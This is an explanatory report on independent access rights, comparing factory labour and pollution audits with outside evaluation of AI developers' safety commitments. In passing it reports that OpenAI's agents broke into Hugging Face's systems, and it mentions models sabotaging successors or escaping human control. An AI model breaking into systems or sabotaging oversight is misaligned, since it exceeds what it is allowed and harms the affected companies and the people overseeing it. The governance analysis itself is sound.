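# Independent access rights as a means of verifying AI developers' safety commitments

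## What are independent access rights, and what would they check?

An independent access right entitles an outside party, by contract or by law, to enter a workplace, see its records or speak with its workers without a manager present. Trade unions and labour-rights groups have long sought such rights in the factories and farms that supply large brands. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face a similar demand, because outsiders mostly cannot check their published safety promises.

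The evidence on whether a developer keeps its safety commitments is inside the company, in test results, approval records, messages between engineers and the memories of staff. Publishing all of it would not solve the problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on AI developers, that many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone therefore has to go in and examine the evidence. The value of a right of access depends on whether it lets a visitor establish things that a company-run audit cannot. A company-run audit here means a check by the company or its buyer, or by a firm that either of them selects and pays.

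### The parts of an access right

An access right has six parts: who may enter, how much notice and time they get, whom they may interview and whether in private, which records they may see, what they may publish, and what protects the people who talk. Weak terms on one of these can leave inspectors with little information, even if the other five are generous. In a hypothetical case, an engineer believes that a colleague cut a safety test short so that a model could ship on time. Real AI evaluators have met most of the obstacles in this case.

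In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside evaluators that study AI models for safety risks: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Such a veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who wants the work to go ahead has a reason to propose people the company will accept.

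In a factory, the usual worry is that managers who know the date of a visit can tidy up beforehand. Evaluators of AI models more often complain that they get too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biology capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release and received four. Under the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, 20 business days or more are often necessary. Being on site does not solve the problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated with two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. Visitors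 with so little time are unlikely to come across the engineer by chance.

So the engineer would have to approach the assessors. Apollo Research works with a list of employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else makes contact, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is not on the list therefore cannot tell Apollo much without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but evaluators often need to find that out during the assessment.

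Records and interviews depend on each other. The engineer's account of a shortened test needs to be checked against the log, but the log may show when the test ended without showing that the team had planned to run it for another week. Such a plan might appear in OpenAI's internal Slack messages, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four evaluators can read them.

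*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, reproduces Apollo's terms for discussions with OpenAI employees. Apollo may not publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information before publication, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms are much better than a ban on publishing. But the publication rule makes the limits on Apollo's access to records more serious, because the fewer documents Apollo can see, the less it can establish without OpenAI's attestation.

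The last part is protection from retaliation, which covers dismissal and any other punishment for what a worker told an outsider. Retaliation can be rare and still spoil an interview if the engineer thinks it possible and knows of nobody outside the company who could reverse it.

### Who can send the evaluator away

Internal auditors may see nearly everything, but they answer to the same executives as the people they check. An outside firm that the company pays has more distance, but the company chose it and can replace it next year. A party that the company cannot dismiss, such as a union with a contract that guarantees entry or an inspector with statutory powers, can publish an unwelcome finding and still come back.

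In AI, payment is a poor guide to whether a check is independent, although it is the usual one. METR, a nonprofit, reports that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. But it has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that only legal mandates would change this.

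Brundage and colleagues would address some of these problems without giving auditors a permanent right of entry. They propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also propose four levels of assurance, ranked by how much the auditor must trust the company. These range from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.

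Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted some safeguards of this sort in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It chooses its own external reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that it consults alongside its board, must approve them. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar firms. They may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. These rules make a candid review more likely, but they do not oblige Anthropic to rehire a critical reviewer.

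### What AI developers promise

Developers set out most of their safety commitments in a safety framework, a document that says what the company will do about severe risks and what level of risk triggers each response. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the software company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate what companies commit to in these documents, which may differ from what they do.

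The wording of these commitments is a bigger obstacle to verifying them than the scores are. Most of the companies say they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Even an inspector with full access could not show that a company had broken a promise to consider something. The wording also matters under California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

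Some commitments are firmer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that it currently requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, and that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

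The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy commits the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and to commission a third-party review of its procedures about once a year. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. For the models' own behavior, the policy gives only an industry-wide recommendation that a developer "should make a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. The July version was the fifth of 2026, so an outsider has to establish which promise was in force on the date being checked.

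The shortest of these documents has the most prominent signatures. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

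- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The third layer is the independent-evaluation pledge. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since cited the accord when announcing outside evaluators, Anthropic in a post on the employee-like access it had begun to give METR. But the accord carries no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Of the six parts of an access right, the pledge covers half of the first, by promising that someone independent will come. It doesn't mention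 notice, interviews, records or the protection of staff, and the only recipient the accord names for the findings is a committee of the company's own board.

### Three kinds of claim

These commitments differ in the evidence needed to show that a developer kept them. Some are about a model's behaviour. Others are about procedure, such as whether a team ran a test or somebody recorded an objection. A third group is about workplace conditions, above all whether staff can raise concerns safely.

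| Kind of claim | Commitment or recommendation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Models will not carry out sabotage that leads towards catastrophe (a recommendation) | Anthropic |
| Procedure | A Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic |
| Procedure | A safety review before a model advances to the next stage | OpenAI |
| Procedure | An outside assessment of whether controls work | White House accord |
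| Conditions | Anonymous reporting and no retaliation | Anthropic |

A visitor can check whether a procedure was followed, such as a review before a release, because there should be a document and several people who remember it. Conditions leave less evidence, since a visitor can confirm from documents that a reporting channel exists, but only the staff can tell whether anyone would dare to use it. Even the staff may not know how a model will behave, because nobody has watched it in every situation it will meet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative about behaviour outside the test settings.

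A single sentence in a framework can contain more than one kind of claim. OpenAI's promise about "High" capability models is partly about procedure (whether the company assessed the risks before deploying the model) and partly about behaviour (whether the risks are in fact small). It also depends on a judgement about what counts as "sufficiently". An evaluator would have to separate these parts before checking any of them.

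One claim can also depend on another. Anthropic will arrange an external review of a Risk Report, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Without such a request, the policy still requires a full external review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic's own leadership and trustees judge the second. According to the policy, one check on their judgement is that many employees will see the unredacted report (at least 200, under a separate commitment) and could object if the public version left out too much. This procedural safeguard therefore depends on a claim about conditions, that those employees feel free to object. An obvious way to check that claim is to interview employees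 privately, with no manager present and their identities protected.

### Why compare AI developers with supply chains?

Clothing brands, supermarkets and electronics companies buy from workplaces that they do not own and their customers never see. Many have published codes of conduct that require suppliers to pay at least the legal wage, keep fire exits clear and let workers join a union. Shoppers cannot tell whether a factory complied. Brands responded by sending in auditors, and unions and labour groups, dissatisfied with the results, pressed for their own access. Both methods have therefore been tried in supply chains on the same sort of promise, and for much longer than AI developers have given outsiders any access.

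The comparison with factories is weak in two ways. First, a brand makes promises about a supplier's factory and can threaten to take its orders elsewhere, so outsiders who persuade the brand may gain access to the factory. An AI developer makes promises about its own offices, and no buyer has the same power over it unless a large customer, an insurer or a government chooses to take that role. Second, a visitor can find a locked fire exit by walking through a factory, but cannot tell by walking through an AI company whether a model would sabotage its successor. Lessons from factories should therefore apply best to claims about conditions and procedure, and least to claims about how models behave.

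## Why do company-run audits miss violations?

Brands usually check their suppliers through social audits, which are inspections of working conditions against a code of conduct. The auditor typically reads the factory's documents, tours the site and interviews some workers. For-profit inspection companies that compete for contracts do much of this work, as Type Investigations reported in *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020).

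A company-run audit can miss violations because the company picks a lenient auditor, managers prepare for the visit or falsify the payroll, workers are afraid to talk, or nobody asked the auditor to check for the violation. Only some of these failures need an outsider with a right of entry to fix them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. The scheme's formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for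 an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants had audits under new rules:

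- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

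The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers re-checked a sample of these plants too and found that auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the researchers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

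The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them. This makes it hard to blame the original problem on incompetent or unusually dishonest firms.

Actual pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report, so it had less reason to clean up.

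The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the system began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. A central fund alone may not be enough, because without re-checks a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor.

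Payment seems to matter less in factory labour audits, though the evidence is weaker. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, a drop from about 6.5 violations per audit to 5.9. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the supplier before.

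These effects look small next to those in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Duflo and colleagues could compare each report with a second measurement of the same chimney or drain, whereas Short and colleagues could only compare audits with other audits. Their comparison cannot detect problems that auditors miss no matter who pays them.

### Notice and false records

Unannounced visits make surprisingly little difference in the data, given that managers with notice can unlock exits, send underage workers home and coach the rest. Short and colleagues found only 0.2 more violations per unannounced audit, which was not statistically significant. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023), a dissertation whose chapter on auditors Short and Toffel co-wrote, found a clearer effect in the records of a single large retailer, where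 unannounced audits turned up about 12% more new violations.

One reason surprise does not help more may be that managers can prepare some deceptions long in advance. A factory can keep one set of time sheets for payroll and another for visitors, so it hardly matters when the auditor arrives.

False records are common. A team at Cornell University obtained audit data from clothing companies, suppliers and other groups, and summarised the results in *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* (The Conversation). About 45% of the 40,458 audits, which covered 13 countries over seven years, relied on false or unreliable information. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, the share was more than half. Kuruvilla (2021), a labour relations scholar at Cornell, devotes a chapter of *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*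 to the reliability of supplier data and the consultants who work around audits.

The errors in these data mostly make suppliers look more compliant than they are. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones did. A brand that averages its audit scores will therefore overestimate its suppliers' compliance, and collecting more audits of the same kind will not correct the average.

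According to AsiaGlobal Online, auditors sometimes suspect that the records are false but have little power to investigate, and neither they nor the brands that hire them often face legal consequences for an inaccurate report. Auditors can check a time sheet by asking workers about their hours, but only if the workers can talk freely.

### What workers do not tell auditors

Company-run audits often fail to detect violations. The clearest sign is that auditors rarely find violations of freedom of association, the right to form and join a union. Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, coded all 805 factory audits that the Fair Labor Association (FLA) conducted between 2002 and 2010. The FLA is a monitoring body that brands and some non-governmental organisations set up in 1999, after unions walked out of the negotiations. Companies provided well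 over half of its budget.

Health and safety made up 40% of the violations that FLA auditors found, wages, benefits and hours made up 31%, and freedom of association made up 5%. In the 19 complaints from outside parties that the FLA investigated during the same period, the share for freedom of association was 32%.

The gap between 5% and 32% exaggerates the problem, since workers' representatives choose what to complain about and care a great deal about union rights, as Anner acknowledges. But his other evidence does not depend on complaints. FLA auditors found no violation of freedom of association in Guatemala in the whole period, although two independent expert ratings put the country among the worst offenders. In 2004 the auditors found no union blacklisting in any factory they audited, while the US State Department reported strong evidence of it in Central American export zones. The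 FLA's findings by country correlated only weakly with the two expert ratings (0.16 and 0.31), while the ratings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.63).

The FLA's code had more benchmarks for freedom of association than for many other subjects, but they were hard to apply. An auditor can count fire extinguishers, but a factory can refuse to hire union members without writing the policy down. An auditor then has to hear about it from someone, and the people who know about it have the most to lose by talking.

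Workers who do talk may still not be believed, as a case in Honduras shows. Anner (2013), in *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, recounts that the FLA received two reports on the clothing company Russell Athletic. One dismissed the claims that the company had violated freedom of association. The other, by an expert with ties to the International Labour Organization, confirmed them and noted that workers were often intimidated because they had to give interviews with managers nearby. The FLA accepted the first report and put the burden of proof on the workers. A better interviewer would not have been enough here, because the FLA could still choose which findings to believe.

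Audits probably miss other kinds of violations besides those of union rights. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* reports that the business network BSR reviewed Sedex audit reports, which suppliers share with many buyers, and found that only 935 of the 235,000 problems recorded over three years were specific to gender. The low count could mean that such problems are rare, but audits are probably missing some of them. Harassment, like blacklisting, tends to come to light only when someone reports it, and in Anner's data harassment and discrimination made up almost twice as large a share of the violations in outside complaints as in audits.

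### Two disasters with different causes

The 2012 fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Pakistan and the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh reveal different weaknesses in social auditing, and its critics often cite both.

Auditors had certified the Ali Enterprises factory only weeks before the fire under SA8000, a standard for working conditions written by the nonprofit Social Accountability International. The fire killed more than 250 people, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025). Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Short and colleagues point out that both clearly violated SA8000. Managers can unlock a door for a visit and lock it afterwards, but barred windows are hard to hide, so it is hard to see how a careful inspection could have passed them. Workers would also have known whether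 the exits were normally locked, and an auditor could have asked them out of management's hearing.

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building of garment factories, was structurally unsound, and its collapse killed 1,134 workers. Kuruvilla counts it among the disasters that happened despite nearly 25 years of company codes and audits. But an ordinary social audit, with its documents, factory tour and interviews, is not designed to establish whether a building can carry the load on its floors. Workers might have reported cracks in a wall, but it would have taken a structural engineer to determine how much weight the columns could bear. After the collapse, many retailers signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement to pay for fire-safety and structural improvements.

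Audits of AI developers could fail in either way. An evaluator might approve a release procedure that staff routinely ignore, as at Ali Enterprises. Or the evaluator might examine the procedure thoroughly but overlook a danger in the model itself, which would be closer to Rana Plaza.

### The case for better audits

Audits still do some good. The FLA's auditors recorded over 14,000 violations in 805 audits, most of which an auditor could see on a tour or work out from a payroll. By the FLA's own count, factories fully or partly corrected 38.5% of freedom of association violations and 72% of all others. The FLA had an incentive to make these figures look good, but the low figure for freedom of association suggests that it did not simply invent successes.

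Companies can also improve their audits a good deal without giving anyone a right of access. Short and colleagues found that better-trained auditors record more violations, and that teams with at least one woman record 6% to 7% more than all-male teams. Palmarozzo studied 11,099 audits of 3,289 factories between 2007 and 2017, some by a retailer's own employees and others by firms it hired. In a sample matched on the factory's country, previous results and other features, the retailer's employees recorded 57% more new violations than the hired firms, 6.5 per audit against 4.3. Switching to a different audit firm raised the count by about 29% compared with sending a new lead auditor from the same firm.

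Palmarozzo explains why the less independent auditors did better by distinguishing shilling, where an auditor covers up for the company under audit, from shirking, where an auditor cuts corners to save money. Independence reduces shilling but can make shirking easier, because an outside firm is harder for whoever commissioned the audit to supervise. The retailer wanted to know what was happening in its suppliers' factories, and its own staff had reason to find out. Consistent with this, hired firms recorded about 21% more violations in countries where the retailer's employees also carried out a fair share of the audits.

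This is a serious objection to treating access rights as the answer to every bad audit. If the problem is an underpaid auditor who skips half the measurements, paying auditors more and checking their work will help more than giving a union the right to enter.

The objection has limits, though, because all of these reforms need somebody who wants the truth and has power over the audited party. In Gujarat this was the regulator, and in Palmarozzo's data it was the retailer. Even a buyer who wants the truth may not get better conditions. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* summarises a study of two brands' suppliers in China, in which neither the buyer's audit scores nor its share of a factory's output was associated with better compliance on wages, hours or social security.

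Re-checks also work best on things that can be measured again. For example, an engineer can take another sample from a drain ten days later. But a second auditor who interviews the same frightened workers in the same room, with the same manager outside, will probably hear the same answers, and the two audits will seem accurate because they agree. Finding more violations is a good sign that auditors are trying harder, but it doesn't show how many violations remain that nobody would mention.

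### What internal audit could fix at an AI developer

There is also a version of the better-audit argument for AI developers. An internal audit function is a team that checks whether its company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. The internal checking team in the White House accord is similar. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues describe how such a team might operate. As of December 2025, they saw little evidence that any independent check covered companies' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

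Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three levels. Auditors could examine the models themselves, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities are sound. They could examine the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Or they could examine governance, such as who approves a release and whether anyone can stop it. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because lines of authority change slowly. But they can also be misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but still left known flaws unpatched.

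An internal team would have advantages over the outside evaluators described earlier. Professional standards call for internal auditors to have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. For the shortened safety test, an internal auditor could open the log, read the team's messages from that week and question the people who ran the test. The auditor could take the log straight from the system, which would make it harder to falsify than if a manager handed over a copy. Because the auditor already works inside the company's security perimeter, sensitive material would not have to leave it.

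Time would also be less of a problem, though still a significant one. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, whereas major AI models were coming out roughly every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Automated checks could run continuously on things like access logs, but someone would have to make sure the checks worked.

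An internal audit team cannot easily give outsiders a reason to believe its findings. Gomez and colleagues note that people may see its work as "marking one's own homework". AI specialists are scarce, so the auditors may come from the safety teams whose controls they then have to check. A waiting period before they audit their former colleagues would help. The company could also hire an outside firm for the whole audit, but it would then have to share its most sensitive information more widely, and the firm might be hoping to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed.

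Palmarozzo's 57% figure is not evidence that in-house auditors would do better at an AI company. The retailer's employees were auditing other companies' factories, while an AI developer's internal auditors would be checking their own employer, which is the least independent arrangement. A large customer that sent its own staff to inspect the developer would be a closer parallel to the retailer.

Internal audit is weakest on workplace conditions. An engineer who fears retaliation has to consider that the auditor works for the same company as the person who might retaliate. Having the auditor report to the board helps if the problem is a middle manager, but much less if it is the chief executive or the board itself. An auditor who promises confidentiality in good faith may still be unable to protect the engineer's job. The board can also keep an unwelcome finding private.

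A developer could borrow another idea from Gujarat by letting an outside body re-check a random fifth of its internal audits without warning. This would encourage the internal auditors to be careful and give the public a reason to trust them. But the outside body would need its own right to see the same logs and speak with the same staff, at times the company did not choose.

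## How do unions gain access to supplier factories?

A union often has no members in a supplier's factory, and the owner has little reason to let it in. One way to gain access is through a global framework agreement, in which a multinational company and a global union federation (an alliance of national unions) agree on labour standards, often for the company's suppliers too. If the company buys enough from a factory, it can get the union access.

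The clothing industry's oldest agreement of this kind is between Inditex, the Spanish company that owns Zara, and IndustriALL, a federation of more than 600 unions. The International Textile, Garment and Leather Workers' Federation, which later merged into IndustriALL, signed it in 2007. It was the industry's only one until H&M signed its own in 2015, according to *15th anniversary of the first Global Framework Agreement* (Garrido Sotomayor and Boix Lluch, 2022). Both men are officials of CCOO, a Spanish union confederation, and coordinated the agreement for the global federation. Most accounts of the factory visits come from them and largely describe their own work.

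### How a brand opens a factory it does not own

A supplier factory's obligations come from Inditex's code of conduct for suppliers, since the factory signs no agreement with the union. The code is an annex to the 2007 *International Framework Agreement* between Inditex and ITGLWF. Under the code, a supplier must admit inspectors whom Inditex sends or appoints, and show them its documents. It needs Inditex's written permission to subcontract and is responsible for its subcontractors' compliance. It may not retaliate against workers for joining a union.

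Suppliers have a reason to comply because they could otherwise lose orders. *Textile multinational signs social responsibility agreement* (Arasanz Díaz) reports that in 2006 Inditex suspended business with 300 of its almost 1,700 suppliers and aimed to concentrate orders on those with the best audit results. *Marruecos* (Boix 2013) describes visits to 14 clothing factories around Tangier that supplied Inditex and two other Spanish brands, Mango and El Corte Inglés. These brands generally bought more than half of a factory's output, and sometimes nearly all of it, which Boix says helped to explain why the owners opened their doors so readily and answered every question. Owners who sold the brands only a small share of their output would have had less reason to cooperate.

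The buyer may also need pressure, which unions in its home country can apply. In 2007 Topy Top, a Peruvian supplier, dismissed 93 trade unionists. The Peruvian union alerted CCOO, which sent a short notice to Inditex's own factories in the Spanish region of Galicia, where it was posted on the walls within hours. Inditex's staff flew to Peru the following week and, together with ITGLWF and the local union, got all 93 their jobs back. Boix and Garrido (2017), who reviewed ten years of the agreement in *Balance sindical de los 10 años del Acuerdo Marco Global con INDITEX*, believe the notice contributed to this quick response.

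Local unions are close enough to hear about problems between visits, and they can go back to the factory after the foreign delegation has left.

### From information to a right of entry

CCOO began pressing Inditex for an agreement in the early 2000s. Inditex had already agreed to let Entreculturas, a charity backed by the Jesuits, help apply its code, but its board turned down a similar arrangement with CCOO because a union was not the same as a charity. Relations improved after April 2005, when the Spectrum factory in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 60 workers. Inditex, which had a trial order there, worked with ITGLWF for several years to compensate the victims.

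The agreement the two sides signed on 4 October 2007 gave the unions information but no right to enter factories. Inditex promised "reasonable information" about its supply chain, each side promised to tell the other about any breach, and a committee of six would review the agreement each year.

The unions gained stronger terms after it emerged in 2011 that a supplier had passed work without permission to workshops in São Paulo, Brazil, where Bolivian migrants worked illegally and many also lived. Boix and Garrido say the case convinced both the unions and Inditex's sustainability department that they needed to know the whole supply chain. In May 2012 the two sides signed a protocol that gave the unions lists of suppliers, Inditex's audit schedule and the right to visit suppliers' sites, as IndustriALL's *ITGLWF, Inditex Global Agreement Improved with Specific Monitoring Devices* (2012) announced.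 The 2014 renewal incorporated the protocol, and a further agreement in 2016 provided for union experts in the main producing countries to help local unions use it.

The next renewal, in November 2019, created a global union committee of nine members. Asia has four seats, western Europe two, and Africa, the Americas and eastern Europe one each. The committee elects a coordinating group of four, two from the Spanish unions and two from unions in the supplier countries. This gives the supplier-country unions a formal say in work that Spanish officials had largely run.

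An October 2022 protocol strengthened the committee and the role of local unions, and provided for a joint work plan. It did not settle the details of access, and the two sides were still working on a separate workplace access protocol, according to IndustriALL (2022). IndustriALL's *Inditex global union committee fighting for workers in the supply chain* (2022) reported that the committee discussed the access protocol the same week and planned joint factory access for 2023.

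### What the terms allow

The main written terms are in two IndustriALL and Inditex documents, the *Protocol to specify the role of trade unions in the enforcement* (the version of the 2012 protocol annexed to the 2014 renewal) and the *Global Framework Agreement* (2019).

| Subject | Written terms |
|---|---|
| Who may enter | IndustriALL and its member unions, whether local, regional or national |
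| Which sites | 2012: any supplier or subcontractor the unions "may deem necessary"; 2019: "reasonable access" to factories in the supply chain |
| Notice | No fixed period; Inditex and the union side agree on the arrangements |
| Contact with workers | No clause on interviews |
| Records | Data on suppliers; under the 2012 protocol, also Inditex's audit schedule |
| Reporting | Unions report breaches to Inditex and IndustriALL, and keep Inditex's information confidential |
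| Correction | 2012: Inditex introduces a corrective action plan for a confirmed breach, and IndustriALL may help to write it and follow it up |

The 2019 wording on entry is weaker than the 2012 wording, because Inditex can dispute whether a request is reasonable but could hardly dispute what the unions thought necessary. Under both texts, though, the unions had to agree the practical arrangements with Inditex. Neither text mentions interviews with workers, which is a larger gap because so many violations come to light only when workers talk. The unions have interviewed workers anyway, but a supplier could object that the texts don't provide for it.

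Inditex also has some influence over the people who enforce the agreement. It pays for the committee's annual meeting and the coordinating group's activities, and it must approve the choice of general coordinator, who handles problems that can't be solved locally. This approval power resembles OpenAI's power to approve members of its evaluators' teams, although local unions can choose their own leaders without Inditex's approval.

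The agreement runs for a year at a time and renews automatically unless one side gives three months' notice. If the two sides disagree about what it means, they may ask the International Labour Organization (ILO) or another third party to mediate, and they promise to follow the mediator's final recommendations. The text sets no penalty for breaking that promise, unlike some later agreements with binding arbitration.

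### A visit from planning to correction

Boix and Garrido describe how a typical visit works. The coordinator proposes a country, and the details are settled at one of the half-yearly meetings with Inditex. Inditex gives the unions its latest audits of the factories. Local unions can propose which factories to visit, though in the early years only the Portuguese union did. Inditex then tells the supplier that the delegation is coming and how it will work, so the visit is never a surprise.

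The visit usually takes a full day:

1. Union and Inditex representatives meet the factory's managers.
2. They tour the factory together, and the union representatives pick workers to interview.
3. The union representatives interview these workers one at a time, without Inditex or the managers. They ask for each worker's contract, clock-in times and pay slips.
4. They meet the workers' elected representatives and the factory union, if there is one.
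5. Everyone meets the managers again, and the unions present their proposals.

Choosing workers on the spot makes it harder for managers to coach them, and interviewers can check the answers against pay slips. But managers learn who is being interviewed when the interviewers ask for that person's file, so the interviews are private only in that no manager is in the room. Inditex also usually provided the interpreter, which might reasonably have worried workers.

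During the Tangier visits, between November 2012 and January 2013, the delegation interviewed 74 workers individually and met 76 staff delegates, the elected representatives provided for by Moroccan law. Boix says the findings agreed with the brands' own audits on the essentials. The interviews added most on bonuses and representation.

About half of the factories recorded bonuses in full on the pay slip. The rest handed over some or all of the money in a separate envelope each month, which avoided social security contributions. An auditor told Boix that the practice was hard to detect from the accounts, because owners treated the bonus as a gift out of their own profits. Interviews did reveal it, because most workers and owners thought it was normal and mentioned it freely.

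Representation was largely a formality. Twelve of the 14 factories had staff delegates, but about 90% of the delegates were line managers, other supervisors or personnel staff. In nine of the 12, almost none of the workers interviewed knew they had delegates. In one factory, the line manager held the vote by walking down the line and asking each worker whom they chose. An auditor who checked only that the factory had held an election might have passed it. None of the 14 factories had a known union, and more than half of the workers interviewed individually said they did not know unions existed or what they did. Boix thinks fear probably explains some of these answers, even though no manager was present.

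Correcting problems took longer. At one factory, many workers had no pay slips and no social security cover. An audit had already found this, and the Spanish buyer had set a deadline for fixing it. By the time of the visit, the factory had registered more workers, but Boix could not tell whether it would finish in time. Here the unions were checking progress on a plan that the buyer had already imposed.

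Outright refusals seem to be rare. *Con los sindicatos de Marruecos en Casablanca* (Garrido Sotomayor, 2017) describes one, which it calls the only refusal of its kind. In March 2016, a clothing factory in Casablanca agreed to admit the delegation but not the Moroccan unions, and the delegation declined to go in without them. Inditex intervened, and a week later the factory wrote that there had been a misunderstanding. The delegation returned in March 2017 with officials from two Moroccan unions, and the managers apologised. Inditex's intervention secured access, but the year's delay could have given a factory time to hide problems.

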